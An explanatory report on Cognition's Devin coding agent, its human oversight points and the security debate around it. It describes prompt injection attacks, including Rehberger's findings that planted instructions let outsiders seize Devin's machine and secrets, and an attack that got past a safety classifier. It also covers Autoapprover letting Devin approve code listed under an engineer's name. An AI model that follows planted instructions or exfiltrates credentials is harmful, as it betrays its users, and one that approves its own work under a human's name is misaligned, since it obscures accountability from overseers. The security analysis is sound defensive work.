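# Cognition AI and the debate over autonomy and human oversight of coding agents

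## What Cognition makes and where people can intervene

Cognition, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, makes Devin, a coding agent. A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out programming work by running commands and editing files, rather than only suggesting text. A customer describes a task in ordinary language, and Devin works on it in its own cloud computer and returns a proposed change to the customer's software.

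Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, announced Devin on March 12, 2024, in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. He described it as a "tireless, skilled teammate" that could build alongside an engineer or finish tasks independently for the engineer to review. Devin had a shell (a window for typed commands), a code editor and a browser, all on a sandboxed cloud machine (a virtual computer separate from the engineer's laptop).

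Cognition raised over $2 billion at a valuation of $48 billion on September 8, 2026, according to its announcement, *Do it all with Devin* (2026). On December 3, Cognition (2026) reported a further round of over $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion, with revenue running at more than $1.4 billion a year. *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026) cites Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, who said on an October 13 earnings call that 14,000 of the bank's engineers use Devin. That figure measures how widely the tool has spread inside one large customer, but not how much of Devin's code the bank keeps.

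### How a change gets into a program

A program's source code, which can run to millions of lines, is called its codebase. Engineers keep it in a repository, which also records every change and who made it. Many companies host their repositories on the website GitHub.

An engineer who wants to change a shared program usually edits a parallel copy of the main version, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which Anthropic defines as "a proposed code change opened for review". Colleagues read the changed lines, comment and ask for corrections, while automated tests run. To merge a pull request is to accept it into the shared codebase. Branch protection is a repository rule that blocks a merge until set checks or approvals are complete. According to GitHub's *About branch protection rules*, once a repository's owners mark certain automated checks as required, nobody can merge into the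 protected branch until all of them pass. The owners choose separately whether to require a person's approval.

GitHub Copilot began by suggesting code that programmers could accept or ignore, so a person decided whether to use each fragment. A coding agent searches the files, edits several of them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, all between one human decision and the next. In this debate, autonomy is how much an agent does between human decisions, and human oversight is a person's ability to see, correct, approve or stop what the agent does. A highly autonomous agent can still leave room for oversight if it keeps a full log and has a working stop button, but people have fewer occasions to use that oversight, and each one covers more code.

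### One bug, from report to repair

People can first intervene before there is any bug to fix, when an administrator connects Devin to GitHub and chooses whether it can access all of the company's repositories or only selected ones. The connection gives Devin broad permissions. Cognition's *Devin GitHub integration* lists, among others, writing to the codebase, opening pull requests, creating new repositories and setting up the automated workflows that run a project's tests. These permissions are tied to the organization rather than the person who starts a session, so everyone allowed to use the connection has the same access through Devin.

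Then someone finds a bug. Cognition's *Devin's Slack Etiquette* includes an example from Slack, the workplace chat service. At 4:53 on a Saturday afternoon an employee named Aidan tags @Devin and writes that session titles in the web app become very short when all the panels are open. The tag starts a session, which is one run of Devin on one task, on its own machine. Devin reads the thread and recent messages in the channel for context, and a minute later it replies that it is looking into the problem. Everyone in the channel can see that it has taken the job. (This is a company's showcase of a small bug. It illustrates how a session ought to go, and is no evidence of how often sessions go that way.)

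Devin next searches the code and, on tasks where a plan would help, proposes one that a person can correct. As of July 2026, according to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin by default waited thirty seconds for feedback and then went ahead. Clicking "Wait for my approval" made it wait until someone answered. Thirty seconds is probably enough for a small fix, such as a title that is too short, but an engineer who assigns a larger job and walks into a meeting would effectively have no approval step under the default.

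After that Devin edits the files, runs the program and tests the result in its own browser. In the example it found that the top bar capped titles at 140 pixels whenever a side panel was open, and removed the cap. A user can follow the work in a single log of commands, edits and browser activity, and can watch the files live as Devin changes them. The user can also stop Devin, take over its machine, fix something by hand and let it resume, though Cognition advises telling Devin what has changed.

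Stopping Devin through Slack takes more care. In a thread, Cognition treats words like "stop" and "be quiet" as a mute, so Devin receives no more of the thread's messages until someone tags it again. An engineer in a hurry could easily confuse this with halting Devin's work. As of May 2026, Cognition's *Slack* listed separate commands, "sleep" to put Devin to sleep and "EXIT" to end the session. Cognition has since added code channels, Slack channels that each serve one session. In these channels, a status marker beside a running log of Devin's actions shows whether it is working, blocked or done, and people can stop it from that marker.

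Three minutes after Aidan's message, Devin opened a pull request. It explained the cause, attached a screenshot of the bug and a video of the fix, and tagged a colleague, Theo, as reviewer. Theo asked for a small layout change, and another colleague asked for the full title to appear when the mouse hovers over it. By 5:12 Devin had made both changes and tested again on desktop and mobile layouts.

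The thread ends before the merge, the step that matters most for oversight. Cognition warns that Devin can hallucinate, introduce bugs and suggest insecure code, and it advises customers to review Devin's work as they would an engineer's. In guidance from December 2025, Cognition describes human engineers reviewing each of Devin's pull requests before deciding whether to merge it. Whether this review is required depends on the customer's repository settings. Cognition recommends branch protection so that required checks pass "before Devin can merge changes", which implies that Devin can merge where no rule prevents it. A rule that requires only passing tests would not require human review either.

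Cognition also sells a tool for this step, Devin Review. It groups related edits, explains them and points out likely bugs. For pull requests on GitHub, a person can approve, request changes or merge from the review page. On new accounts, the tool automatically checks Devin's own pull requests, and Devin then fixes the findings, dismisses them or passes them to a person. Dismissed findings do not appear as comments on GitHub, but readers can still find them on the review page.

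One feature, Autoapprover, can approve selected pull requests without a human reviewer. It is in beta and does nothing until a customer writes a rule saying which pull requests it may judge. It checks whether the change matches its author's stated intent, whether it keeps the code maintainable, and whether a mistake in it could cause an incident, then either approves the pull request or leaves the decision to a person. Autoapprover does not merge, but its approval can satisfy a branch protection rule, and a repository with automatic merging turned on will then merge the change without anyone looking at it. GitHub does not let authors review their own pull requests, so Cognition tells customers who want these approvals to have Devin open the pull requests under an engineer's name. The history then lists the engineer as the author and Devin as the approver, even though Devin wrote the code.

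Once a change is live, people can still watch how the software behaves and repair what breaks. Cognition's *Introducing Auto-Triage* describes how Devin can help by monitoring incoming alerts and bug reports, investigating them, and tagging the right engineer or opening a pull request. The customer's standing instruction starts each job, so nobody has to assign it. People can see and correct the diagnosis in the Slack thread, and they can cap how much computing an automation uses and how often it runs. These caps are useful because an automation can repeat work unnecessarily. In the first version of channel watching, a dozen related messages about one unreliable deployment set off a dozen separate investigations, and Cognition had to add a long-running agent that first decides whether a message describes a new problem.

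### What the agent can touch and what it must ask

At each of these steps, people have to decide what the agent can access and what it needs permission to do. The two are easy to confuse because both feel like "control". But limits on access hold even when nobody is paying attention, whereas the value of a permission request depends on how carefully someone reviews it.

Real Python, a programming education site, describes the command-line version of Cognition's Devin as an agent that runs in the terminal and works with the user's local files, shell and credentials. Its Bypass and Autonomous modes both reduce how often Devin asks for approval. Cognition recommends Bypass to people who trust the agent with their whole machine. In Autonomous mode, the operating system limits which files and internet domains the agent can access. A user might notice little difference between the modes from the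 approval prompts alone, but a mistake in Bypass could do far more damage.

The cloud version relies mainly on keeping Devin separate from the engineer's laptop and the passwords stored on it. Because of this separation, Devin can run commands on its own machine without asking about each one. If a user connects a personal computer to a cloud session, Cognition requires approval for each action Devin takes with its tools on that computer, unless the user turns on bypass.

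Although Devin runs separately from the user's laptop, it can still work on the repositories the administrator selected and use any credentials that people have given it. When a person logs in to a website through Devin's browser, the login lasts for the rest of the session and, with the person's approval, can carry over to future ones. Customers can restrict this access with a security profile, Cognition's named set of limits on what a session can reach and change. A profile may include a network allowlist, which lists the only internet destinations the machine may reach. Every restriction in a profile is optional. When Devin meets a blocked destination, it asks a person for access. Approval usually widens its reach for that session, so a careless approval can undo a carefully chosen restriction.

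Reach matters so much because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Mistral's *Security*, written for users of the French company's coding agent, lists repository files, command output, web pages and pull request comments as places where such instructions can be hidden. A bug report could contain a hidden line telling the agent to send a password to an outside address, and the engineer who assigned the bug might never see it.

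The dispute is over whether this arrangement leaves people enough control. Cognition says it has held since its founding in 2024 that engineers should work like architects and delegate the execution to agents. In November 2026 the company launched Devin Bots, persistent agents that divide a project among several Devin agents and manage them, and Wu told Shao that software was becoming "self-driving" but that it was "always up to the human where we're driving to". Security critics doubt that anyone should leave an agent to work alone when it reads untrusted text, holds credentials and can reach the internet, even on its own machine. Critics concerned with reliability and accountability question whether people can properly review the amount of code that agents produce, since a change can pass every test and still be one that the project's maintainers would not accept. They also ask who is responsible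 for a fault that review misses.

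## Cognition's case for delegating work to agents

Cognition argued in September 2026 that companies want more software than their engineers have time to write, so they leave products unbuilt, postpone upgrades and leave vulnerabilities unfixed. The company wants engineers to work more like architects, deciding what to build and how the parts fit together, while "swarms of agents" carry out the work. On its home page, Cognition assigns strategy, system design and problem solving to the engineers and "the repetitive engineering work" to the agents.

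In Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer*, a joint interview with Walden Yan, Cognition's co-founder and chief product officer, Wu said that Cognition's engineers no longer type code. He expects people to work with specifications and diagrams, and English to become the "source of truth" for how they build software. (Anthropic supplies some of Devin's models, and the interview also promotes them.) Wu denies that Cognition aims to replace engineers. According to AI Directory's *Cognition Scott Wu AI coding agents shouldn't replace humans*, he said in May 2026 that the company had "never thought about it as replacing humans", and he placed Devin's ability "somewhere between a junior and a mid-level engineer". Cognition reports that Devin committed 89% of the code that its engineers added to their repositories. If both that figure and Wu's assessment of Devin are right, an agent less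 capable than a mid-level engineer writes most of Cognition's code, and the quality of that code depends heavily on how well people direct and check the agent.

Wu answers that more capable models need more ways for people to direct them and inspect the results. He told Shao that an engineer could set a Devin Bot's priorities, explain the team's project board to it and ask for updates at chosen times. He compared this to an office where colleagues discuss requirements at a whiteboard and try out what they have built. He made a similar point in a June 2025 conference talk. According to AI Engineer's account, a tool that predicts a line of code needs different support from an agent that investigates a bug, and an agent responsible for a whole backlog needs different support again.

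Users "systematically under-specify tasks", Wu told Anthropic, because they know things that the agent doesn't, and a wrong starting point can lead to errors in everything that follows. Cognition therefore wants Devin to ask questions early, and it monitors long runs for signs that the agent has gone off track.

The plan also requires evidence that lets an engineer judge the work without reading every line of code. Wu's favorite example is a video in which Devin clicks through the feature it has just repaired. The video is good evidence that the repair works for the steps Devin tried, but it would reveal little about a database query that slows down under heavy use or a missing permission check on a page Devin never opened. To catch those problems, someone still has to read the code or have good reason to trust the tests.

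### From "fully autonomous" to teammate

In its 2024 list of blog posts, Cognition introduced Devin as "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". In the more modest launch post, Wu wrote that Devin reported its progress in real time, accepted feedback and worked through design choices with the user "as needed". He also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of issues without help on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. Cognition ran the test itself, on a random quarter of the benchmark. The result was a large advance, but Devin still failed on about six issues in seven, so although it worked without help, people plainly had to check what it produced.

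Cognition initially advised customers to start with small jobs, such as simple bugs, and to split large tasks into pieces of under three hours, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*. It also recommended giving Devin "tasks that you know how to do yourself". This is a sound rule for oversight, since a reviewer who could have written a change is more likely to recognize a bad one. But it is hard to reconcile with Wu's hope that many more people will build software by describing it in English, because most of them could not have written the code.

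Cognition's product update of December 3, 2024 made Devin easier to correct. Engineers could now work with it through Slack threads and review comments on pull requests, "just as you would with human teammates", in Cognition's words. They could also hand it tasks from their code editor. When Devin became generally available a week later, Cognition was calling it a "collaborative AI teammate". The change was partly marketing, but it also let engineers correct Devin where they already corrected each other.

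In March 2025, Wu compared app-building tools such as Lovable and Bolt to cruise control, which does much of the driving but still needs a driver. According to TBPN Digest's *Scott Wu of Cognition AI on Devin becoming team's top code committer* (2025), he expected software that would let people describe what they want and step back entirely, but thought complex company codebases still needed engineers to direct the work precisely.

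Devin 2.0, released in April 2025, gave those engineers a shared editor and plans they could change. According to Cognition's *Work with Devin*, Devin first makes a quick assessment, citing the code it identifies as relevant, and then usually writes a more detailed plan with further citations and snippets. Clicking a citation opens the code in Devin's editor, and the user can tell Devin to disregard a search result. An engineer can therefore notice that Devin is about to change the wrong file before it has changed anything, when the mistake is easiest to fix. The thirty-second default limits this benefit, since checking several citations could easily take longer.

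Cognition also bought Windsurf, the maker of a code editor, in 2025. The deal included the editor, the intellectual property, most of the staff and more than 350 business customers, according to *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. After the purchase, Cognition offered Devin for tasks that could be separated out, done in the cloud and checked, and Windsurf for developers who wanted to stay in control inside their editor. Huxiu interprets this as a retreat from an overly aggressive bet on full autonomy. That is plausible, but the purchase also more than doubled Cognition's annual recurring revenue, so the company had a good reason to make it regardless of its views on autonomy.

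### Explaining changes to the reviewer

Wu told Anthropic that as writing code gets easier, "you actually start thinking about all the other parts of the process". Review is an obvious example, because an engineer who receives ten pull requests a day from agents has to understand ten changes without having designed them.

Cognition's *Devin Review* describes a tool meant to help people review pull requests. The tool first gives a short overview of what a pull request does and affects. It then shows the edits in groups instead of the usual alphabetical list of files. If Devin moved a block of code between files, the tool shows a move, whereas an ordinary comparison might show a long deletion and an equally long addition. Reviewers can ask questions and get answers that draw on the rest of the codebase. The tool also distinguishes likely bugs from "flags", which are remarks that may need action,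 and lists security problems separately.

The tool posts bugs and security findings as comments on the pull request, but flags marked for investigation stay on the review page unless an administrator changes the setting. It also posts an automated check, which by default passes once the review finishes, whatever the review found. A company that makes this check a condition of merging and keeps the default therefore requires only that a review took place. Administrators can choose a stricter condition, such as no findings.

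Devin can also split a large change into a series of pull requests, each building on the one below, which makes each piece easier to read. Merging one also merges every open pull request beneath it. The merge button shows how many changes it will merge, but a hurried reviewer could still accept several after reading only one.

Devin Review finds an average of two bugs per pull request, 58% of them severe, according to ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, a summary of an article Cognition published in April 2026. Cognition's figures suggest that the tool finds real problems and that the code it reviews has many of them. To decide whether to read a change personally, an engineer would need to know what share of serious bugs the tool misses, which these figures don't measure.

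### Repairs before anyone is called

During 2026, Cognition also expanded what Devin does without being asked, although its earlier changes had looked like a steady move from full autonomy toward an agent working alongside an engineer. In September, the company described Devin as capable of "more directed, yet proactive action" and gave Auto-Triage as one example.

Devin Oncall, released on October 15, 2026, goes further by investigating alerts about failures in live services, and it can sometimes fix the problem itself. Software companies usually have an automated system that pages an on-call engineer, day or night, when such a failure occurs. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the product as a step toward customers "making their software self-driving".

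Cognition gives accounts from several customers. At Reducto, Devin detected worrying trends across several alerts and opened an incident on its own, well before Reducto's production alerts went off. Devin is now the first to handle most engineering alerts, and it often fixes a medium-severity problem, or prepares and tests a pull request, before paging an engineer for review. Reducto's co-founder Raunak Chowdhuri said that "for the most part" engineers no longer get paged. At AngelList, Devin handled half of the incidents from start to finish. It also correctly identified root causes 3.5 times as often as Sky, AngelList's in-house tool, which the company then retired.

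These are customers' results in a product announcement, and the 3.5-fold figure is less impressive than it sounds. If both tools faced similar incidents, Sky was right in at most 29% of them, since Devin can't have been right in more than 100%. AngelList had good reason to replace Sky, but the ratio doesn't show how often Devin is wrong. A wrong diagnosis also matters more once the agent can act on it.

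Rachleff and colleagues acknowledge that agents have been bad at this work. Until the past year, agents declared too quickly that they had found the answer, searched too narrowly, and attempted large code changes when returning to the previous version would have been enough. Even now, they write, agents tend to stop at the first plausible cause in a complicated live system. Cognition's remedy is a second "review" agent, which runs alongside Devin and examines its recent reasoning, tool use and results, but leaves Devin to decide how to investigate. If a service fails ten minutes after an engineer releases new code, for example, Devin might blame the release because of the timing. The review agent should object that the timing is only a lead, and point to any measurements that contradict the theory.

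A second agent takes over a job that engineers used to do, telling the first agent to "dig deeper". It is likely to catch some careless mistakes by checking the steps of an argument. It may be less useful when both agents lack the same fact about the company's systems, which an experienced engineer might remember. Cognition also reports that Devin Oncall solved all 17 faults in SREGym-Lite, a benchmark of failures in live systems. A rival product also solved all 17, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best tools.

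Incident response is probably one of the better places to give an agent more freedom, because delay is expensive and many first repairs, such as restoring an earlier version or adding servers, are easy to undo. However, some of Reducto's fixes happen before an engineer is called, whereas in the Slack example from the previous section, people could comment before the fix went live.

### Giving a Bot a goal

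Devin Bots, launched in November 2026, extend the same approach to long projects. Shao gives the example of a company that asks a Bot for an Android version of its iPhone app. The Bot divides the work among Devin agents and, once the app is finished, updates it as the iPhone version changes. A Bot joins the team's Slack as a member, keeps context across weeks, and contacts people when it is blocked or needs a decision. Several colleagues can direct the same Bot. Each Bot can have its own budget and runs on a separate cloud computer with network controls. Administrators choose which repositories and tools it can access.

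Cognition wrote in December that Bots were already "turning every bug report into a shipped fix" for some customers and keeping response times under 150 milliseconds for all but the slowest 1% of requests. Unlike the tasks Devin received in 2024, these goals are ongoing, with no natural end at which the agent hands everything back. Bots already go a fair way toward the "far-out vision" Yan described to Anthropic, in which Devin would take much higher-level goals, think up its own tasks and assemble its own engineering team.

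Wu calls the direction "self-driving software", with people choosing the destination. The comparison leaves out that, in software, how a goal is met often matters as much as the goal. A Bot told to keep an app fast could improve a slow query, rent more servers or remove a useful feature that takes time to load. All three might meet the target, but the company would presumably want a say in the third. Whether it gets one depends on which changes the Bot classifies as decisions for people and which require approval.

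Cognition lets customers decide which changes a Bot can make without approval. Shao reports that this decision is part of handing over a project, so what a Bot may merge or deploy alone differs from one company to another. The customer's settings for branch protection, Autoapprover and automatic merging presumably matter as much for a Bot's pull requests as for any other. Many companies deploy merged code automatically, so a Bot that can merge code there can in effect deploy it too.

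### Why Cognition changed its mind about teams of agents

Only 17 months before the Bots appeared, Yan published an essay called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. He proposed two principles, described in *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025). The first is that agents should share their full working records, because individual messages leave too much out. The second is that every action carries implicit decisions, so agents that act separately can make conflicting ones.

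Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* retells Yan's example of agents building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One agent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that neither looks nor moves like the one in the game, and a third has to combine them. Yan was still making the argument that September in a session hosted by jxnl, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which compared the problem to a game of telephone, where information gets lost each time someone passes it on.

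In April 2026 Cognition (2026) wrote that "the landscape is different", but Yan's revised position was fairly narrow. He wrote on Cognition's blog that a smaller class of multi-agent systems now worked, "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". Several agents can advise or check, but one agent at a time makes the changes. The review agent in Devin Oncall fits this description well, as does Devin Review as long as one agent does the fixing. ZenML reports that Cognition was also running manager agents on week-long tasks that spanned several pull requests, and that it still had trouble training models to delegate and to communicate with one another.

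A month before Yan's revision, Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduced a version in which one Devin divides a large task, assigns the parts, monitors progress and resolves conflicts. Cognition said that a single agent loses focus as material piles up in a long session, so each managed Devin gets "a clean slate" and a narrow job. The coordinator can read the full records of the agents under it, but each of those agents starts without the history of the others, which is nearly the opposite of Yan's first principle.

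Parallel agents working under a coordinator suit some jobs. One of Cognition's examples is replacing an icon library throughout a codebase, where the parts hardly affect each other and each agent can test its own. An Android app is harder to divide because its screens have to share a design, a way of storing data and many small conventions. When two agents edit the same line, the repository software reports a conflict. When they make incompatible assumptions about how the app should behave, as in the Flappy Bird example, there may be no error message, and the coordinator has to notice the problem. Better models may well handle this more often, but Yan's April explanation supports agents that advise and review more clearly than it supports agents that write in parallel.

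The arrangement also gives each person much more to oversee, which changes what they can realistically inspect. In the March version, people could still open each managed Devin's session and message it directly, and the coordinator could pause or stop any of them. But someone supervising ten sessions will probably read the coordinator's summary and open one or two.

### Counting merged pull requests

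Cognition offers its growth as evidence that delegation works. Daily merged pull requests from Devin rose 95% between the September and December funding rounds, according to Cognition, and use of Bots among dozens of early customers grew tenfold in two weeks. The company also reports a 4.5-fold rise in merged pull requests per message. At that rate, an engineer who once sent Devin nine messages to get two pull requests merged would now send two.

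The ratio of merged pull requests to human messages is a reasonable sign that Devin needs less correction, and merging is a tougher standard than finishing. But a pull request has no fixed size, so splitting the same work into smaller pieces raises the ratio, and work that starts from an alert may need no message from a person. The ratio also doesn't account for the time reviewers spend or whether the merged code later fails or has to be removed. It would rise if engineers stopped asking questions, too, so while Cognition takes fewer messages per change to mean a better agent, it could equally mean less oversight.

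Evidence from customers has similar gaps. Cognition credits Devin with cutting Citi's spending on technology vendors by 30%. Fraser, the bank's chief executive, described this slightly differently on the earnings call that Shao cites, saying that Devin had made in-house development more efficient and that the saving came from bringing work in-house. *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies* (Dina, 2026) reports a broader survey by McKinsey, the consulting firm that now sells Devin alongside Cognition. McKinsey asked 334 product and engineering leaders about AI in general. Productivity more than doubled in the top quarter of organizations and fell in 30% of organizations overall.

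## The security critics' case and Cognition's controls

Security critics object most to combining untrusted text, credentials and internet access in one session. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The Summer of Johann* (2025). Someone who plants instructions in a bug report has much less to gain if the agent holds no secrets or has no way to send them out. When an agent has all three, the customer depends on the model to recognize and ignore the planted instructions.

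The critics don't think anyone should depend on a model to resist planted instructions. A language model takes in its user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of words, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it treat only the request as an order. Resisting 99 of every 100 planted instructions would be a good result, but an attacker could still succeed by planting a thousand. The critics therefore want limits built into the agent's environment, where they apply whatever the model outputs.

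Willison doubts that people can keep untrusted text away from agents they use to read bug reports, web pages and chat messages. The remaining options are to restrict an agent's access to secrets and its ability to send data out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) makes a similar argument from a developer's perspective. It says that asking users to approve actions proved fallible, so the company also tries to limit the possible damage by controlling the agent's environment.

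### Rehberger's report on Devin

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, paid $500 for a month of Devin in 2025. In *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, published that August on his blog, Embrace The Red, he divides the makers of coding agents into two groups. Some start with a few functions, such as reviewing code, and slowly add more while keeping a person in the loop. Others give an agent "access to everything possible and hope for the best". He prefers the first approach and gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as his example of it.

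That contrast has since become less clear. By August 2026 Anthropic had made Claude Code default to "auto mode", which relies on a classifier to block dangerous actions. According to Willison, Rehberger then reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Willison says, Claude detected a harmful program but the classifier stopped it from shutting the program down. Rehberger advises people who leave any agent unattended to run it in a container, virtual machine or sandbox, restrict its outgoing traffic, monitor it and keep credentials away from it. Devin has always run on its own machine, which satisfies the first part of this advice. The disagreement with Cognition is mostly about outgoing traffic and credentials.

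Rehberger found in 2025 that instructions planted in material Devin read could let an outsider take control of Devin's machine and obtain the secrets stored there. He reported this to Cognition on April 6, and Cognition acknowledged the report a few days later. He says Cognition then did not answer his questions about a fix or coordinated publication for more than 120 days, so he published his findings. Cognition appears never to have responded to them publicly.

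Many other products shared this weakness. In the first half of that August, Rehberger also published reports on ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Google's Jules, among others. Vendors fixed some of the problems, and Willison thought most of the rest went unfixed because fixing them would have made the tools much less useful. This is plausible for Devin, which has to download packages and read documentation to do its job. It doesn't explain Cognition's silence, though, since the company could have answered Rehberger's questions without changing the product.

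Cognition has fixed other flaws, including one in the access controls for Devin sessions, which it patched in December 2024 according to *Devin Agent Security Risks*, a rating of the product by the security vendor Adversa AI. Requiring proper authentication was enough to fix that flaw, but prompt injection has no equivalent fix, so Cognition can only make it less likely to succeed and limit the damage when it does.

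The company has also changed how it takes vulnerability reports. Cognition's *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025), the policy in force when Rehberger wrote, asked researchers to send an email. Since May 2026, Cognition has directed them to HackerOne, a service that handles such reports, and promised an acknowledgement within 48 hours. Rehberger had received an acknowledgement but no answer about the fix, and the newer policy promises such an answer only "as quickly as possible". It also asks researchers not to publish until Cognition has resolved the problem, so someone in Rehberger's position who complied might have to stay silent indefinitely.

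Rehberger ran his tests on his own account, so they show that an attack was possible but not how often attacks happen to customers. In an essay Willison discussed in December 2025, Rehberger responded to people who take comfort in that by borrowing Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance," an idea that helps explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It describes how organizations that skip a precaution without an accident come to treat the lack of one as proof of safety.

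### Why Cognition moves agents off laptops

Cognition's case for separate cloud machines starts with the security risks of developers' laptops. Jack Cable (2026) writes in *A Practical Guide to Security in November 2026*, a post on Cognition's blog, that these laptops run a huge amount of other people's code, including downloaded packages, editor extensions and AI agents that execute commands on their own. An attacker who compromises any of it can reach everything the developer can.

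Cable's main example is the theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Attackers got into several engineers' laptops through a fake job interview and a tampered installer. One laptop held a deployment token, a credential for releasing software, which let the attackers reach the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Cable also describes a malicious version of a popular extension for the Cursor code editor, which tried to install a permanent backdoor on users' machines. Extensions update automatically, so users could have received the malicious version without doing anything. Fewer than 5,000 people installed it.

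When an agent has its own machine, a harmful package it installs ends up there instead of on the user's laptop. Cognition's *Devin Security* (2026) adds that this design lets each session reproduce a problem, change the code and test it independently, so thousands can run at once. Wu's promise that people choose where a Devin Bot is heading also depends partly on the Bot's isolation and network controls, because an outsider who took it over would choose its direction instead. Virtual machines can have flaws too, and Cable lists a recent one in KVM, the Linux software that runs them, that let code inside a virtual machine take control of the host computer.

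Cable makes a good case against keeping important credentials on a laptop, but this only partly answers Rehberger, whose finding concerned Devin's own cloud machine. Binance's attackers needed the token more than the laptop. If a company gave Devin the same token, anyone who took over Devin's session could use it from there. Cable writes that a compromised developer machine "should never be enough to compromise production environments", and a customer would be wise to apply that rule to Devin's machine too.

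### What a security profile restricts

Security profiles are Cognition's main tool for limiting the damage from such a takeover. They were generally available by August 2026, over a year after Rehberger's report. They let an administrator set five kinds of restriction.

| What a session can use | With no profile | With the restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet destinations | Any | Only those on the allowlist, plus those Devin needs to function |
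| Connected tools, such as a database or error tracker | Any the organization has installed | Only those on a list |
| Devin's own management functions | Can start other sessions and edit shared instructions | Can only read |
| Repositories open to Devin | Can copy code, upload changes and open pull requests | Can only copy code |
| GitHub token | May be on the machine, for direct use of GitHub's features | No token, though Devin can still work through its ordinary repository connection |

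Read-only repository access suits a session that investigates a problem, but it prevents Devin from opening a pull request, which is what most customers want from it. Removing the GitHub token limits Devin much less, because it can still open pull requests without the token. Cognition also rejects any profile that combines read-only access with a token. Otherwise, an administrator might restrict the repositories and accidentally leave the agent a second way to change them.

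The network and tool lists work independently. If a profile allows a connected tool, Devin can reach it even when its address isn't on the network allowlist. So a company that restricts network addresses but not tools leaves every installed tool available, including any that can send messages outside the company. A wildcard entry on the network allowlist can cover every address under a domain, and Willison warns that some cloud providers let anyone rent an address under their domains.

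Administrators can apply a profile to the whole enterprise, one organization within it, automations, a single session, or the sessions a Bot starts. The most specific profile normally applies. A "recommended" profile is a default that people with the right permission can replace or switch off at lower levels. A "mandatory" profile can be tightened at lower levels but not loosened. The same rules govern any further sessions Devin starts, so it can't avoid a restriction by delegating the work. Engineers without the permission can't change profiles, but they can see whether one governs their session and what network access the session has.

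Suppose an enterprise's mandatory profile allows sites A and B, and a team's profile allows B and C. The team's session can reach only B, plus the destinations Devin needs to function. If Devin asks for C and a hurried engineer approves, the session still can't reach it. Approval could add A, which is on the enterprise's list, as long as the team's profile is only recommended.

If the enterprise profile is only recommended, the team's list replaces the enterprise's, and the session in the same example can reach B and C. An administrator who looked only at the enterprise list would wrongly think the session could reach A but not C.

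These limits apply only once someone sets them up. As of late November 2026, the default at every level was "inherit", which leaves the choice to the level above, and if no level has a profile, the session runs without the limits. Cognition advises customers to start with a recommended profile, watch its effects, and make it mandatory once the allowlist covers what teams legitimately need. This is sensible because a list that is too short will break ordinary work, but teams can switch off the restriction until the profile is mandatory.

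Adversa AI likewise reports that Devin, by default, has unrestricted internet access and doesn't need approval for individual actions. It gives Devin 3 points out of 15 for defense and credits it with isolating each session. The score deserves less weight than the description of the defaults, because Adversa relies heavily on Rehberger's 2025 demonstrations and gives no points for screening incoming messages, which Cognition now offers.

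### Rehberger's advice and what Cognition adopted

Rehberger sent Cognition six recommendations with his report, including one to block outgoing connections by default. He added in Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* that customers should have fine-grained control over access. Security profiles provide that control, but customers have to turn on the block themselves. A stricter default is feasible. Docker's *Default security posture* describes sandboxes that block all outgoing traffic unless a rule allows it, though someone has to maintain the rules.

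He also wanted people to approve sensitive operations through a separate channel, not in the chat with the agent. Cognition has done this only in part. GitHub's branch protection works outside the chat, but it covers code changes, not actions such as running a command that uploads a file. When Devin asks for access to a blocked site, planted instructions may have shaped the request the person reads, though a mandatory profile limits what a mistaken approval can do.

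Rehberger thought Cognition should tell customers not to connect Devin to private networks, because an attacker who controlled its machine could move on to other systems. Cognition does roughly the opposite. Its *Devin Docs* gives instructions for connecting Devin through a VPN and describes Devin Connect, a gateway to a customer's internal systems. When a profile has a network allowlist, a system behind the gateway must be on both that list and the gateway's own. Large companies keep much of their code and data on private networks, so following Rehberger's advice would rule out a lot of the work they want Devin to do. He gave users milder advice, which was not to connect Devin to a corporate network without fully understanding the risks.

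Another recommendation was to warn customers that an attacker could obtain any secret on Devin's machine. Cognition instead advises them to share and store credentials through its Secrets feature. Secure storage protects a password until a session needs it, but according to Adversa AI, the password then sits on Devin's machine as an environment variable, a setting that programs running there can read. Cognition also has a better control, which gives Devin short-lived access to cloud services so that a stolen credential soon expires.

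Rehberger's last two recommendations concerned detection. He pointed out that Devin's machines lacked security software, and he proposed a monitor that would step in when Devin visited untrusted sites or downloaded programs. Cognition's *AI Guardrails* describes a narrower tool, available only to enterprise customers. It checks messages to Devin and comments on pull requests for signs of prompt injection and attempts to extract data, and administrators choose whether to log a suspicious message, warn the user or block it. The tool could catch a hostile comment on a pull request, but it is less useful against a web page that Devin opens during a task, which is where Rehberger wanted the monitor.

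### Where the restrictions stop

Changes to a profile don't affect sessions that are already running, because a session loads its rules only when it starts, wakes or reboots. If a security team suspects that someone has taken over a session, it has to stop the session or restart it under a tighter profile.

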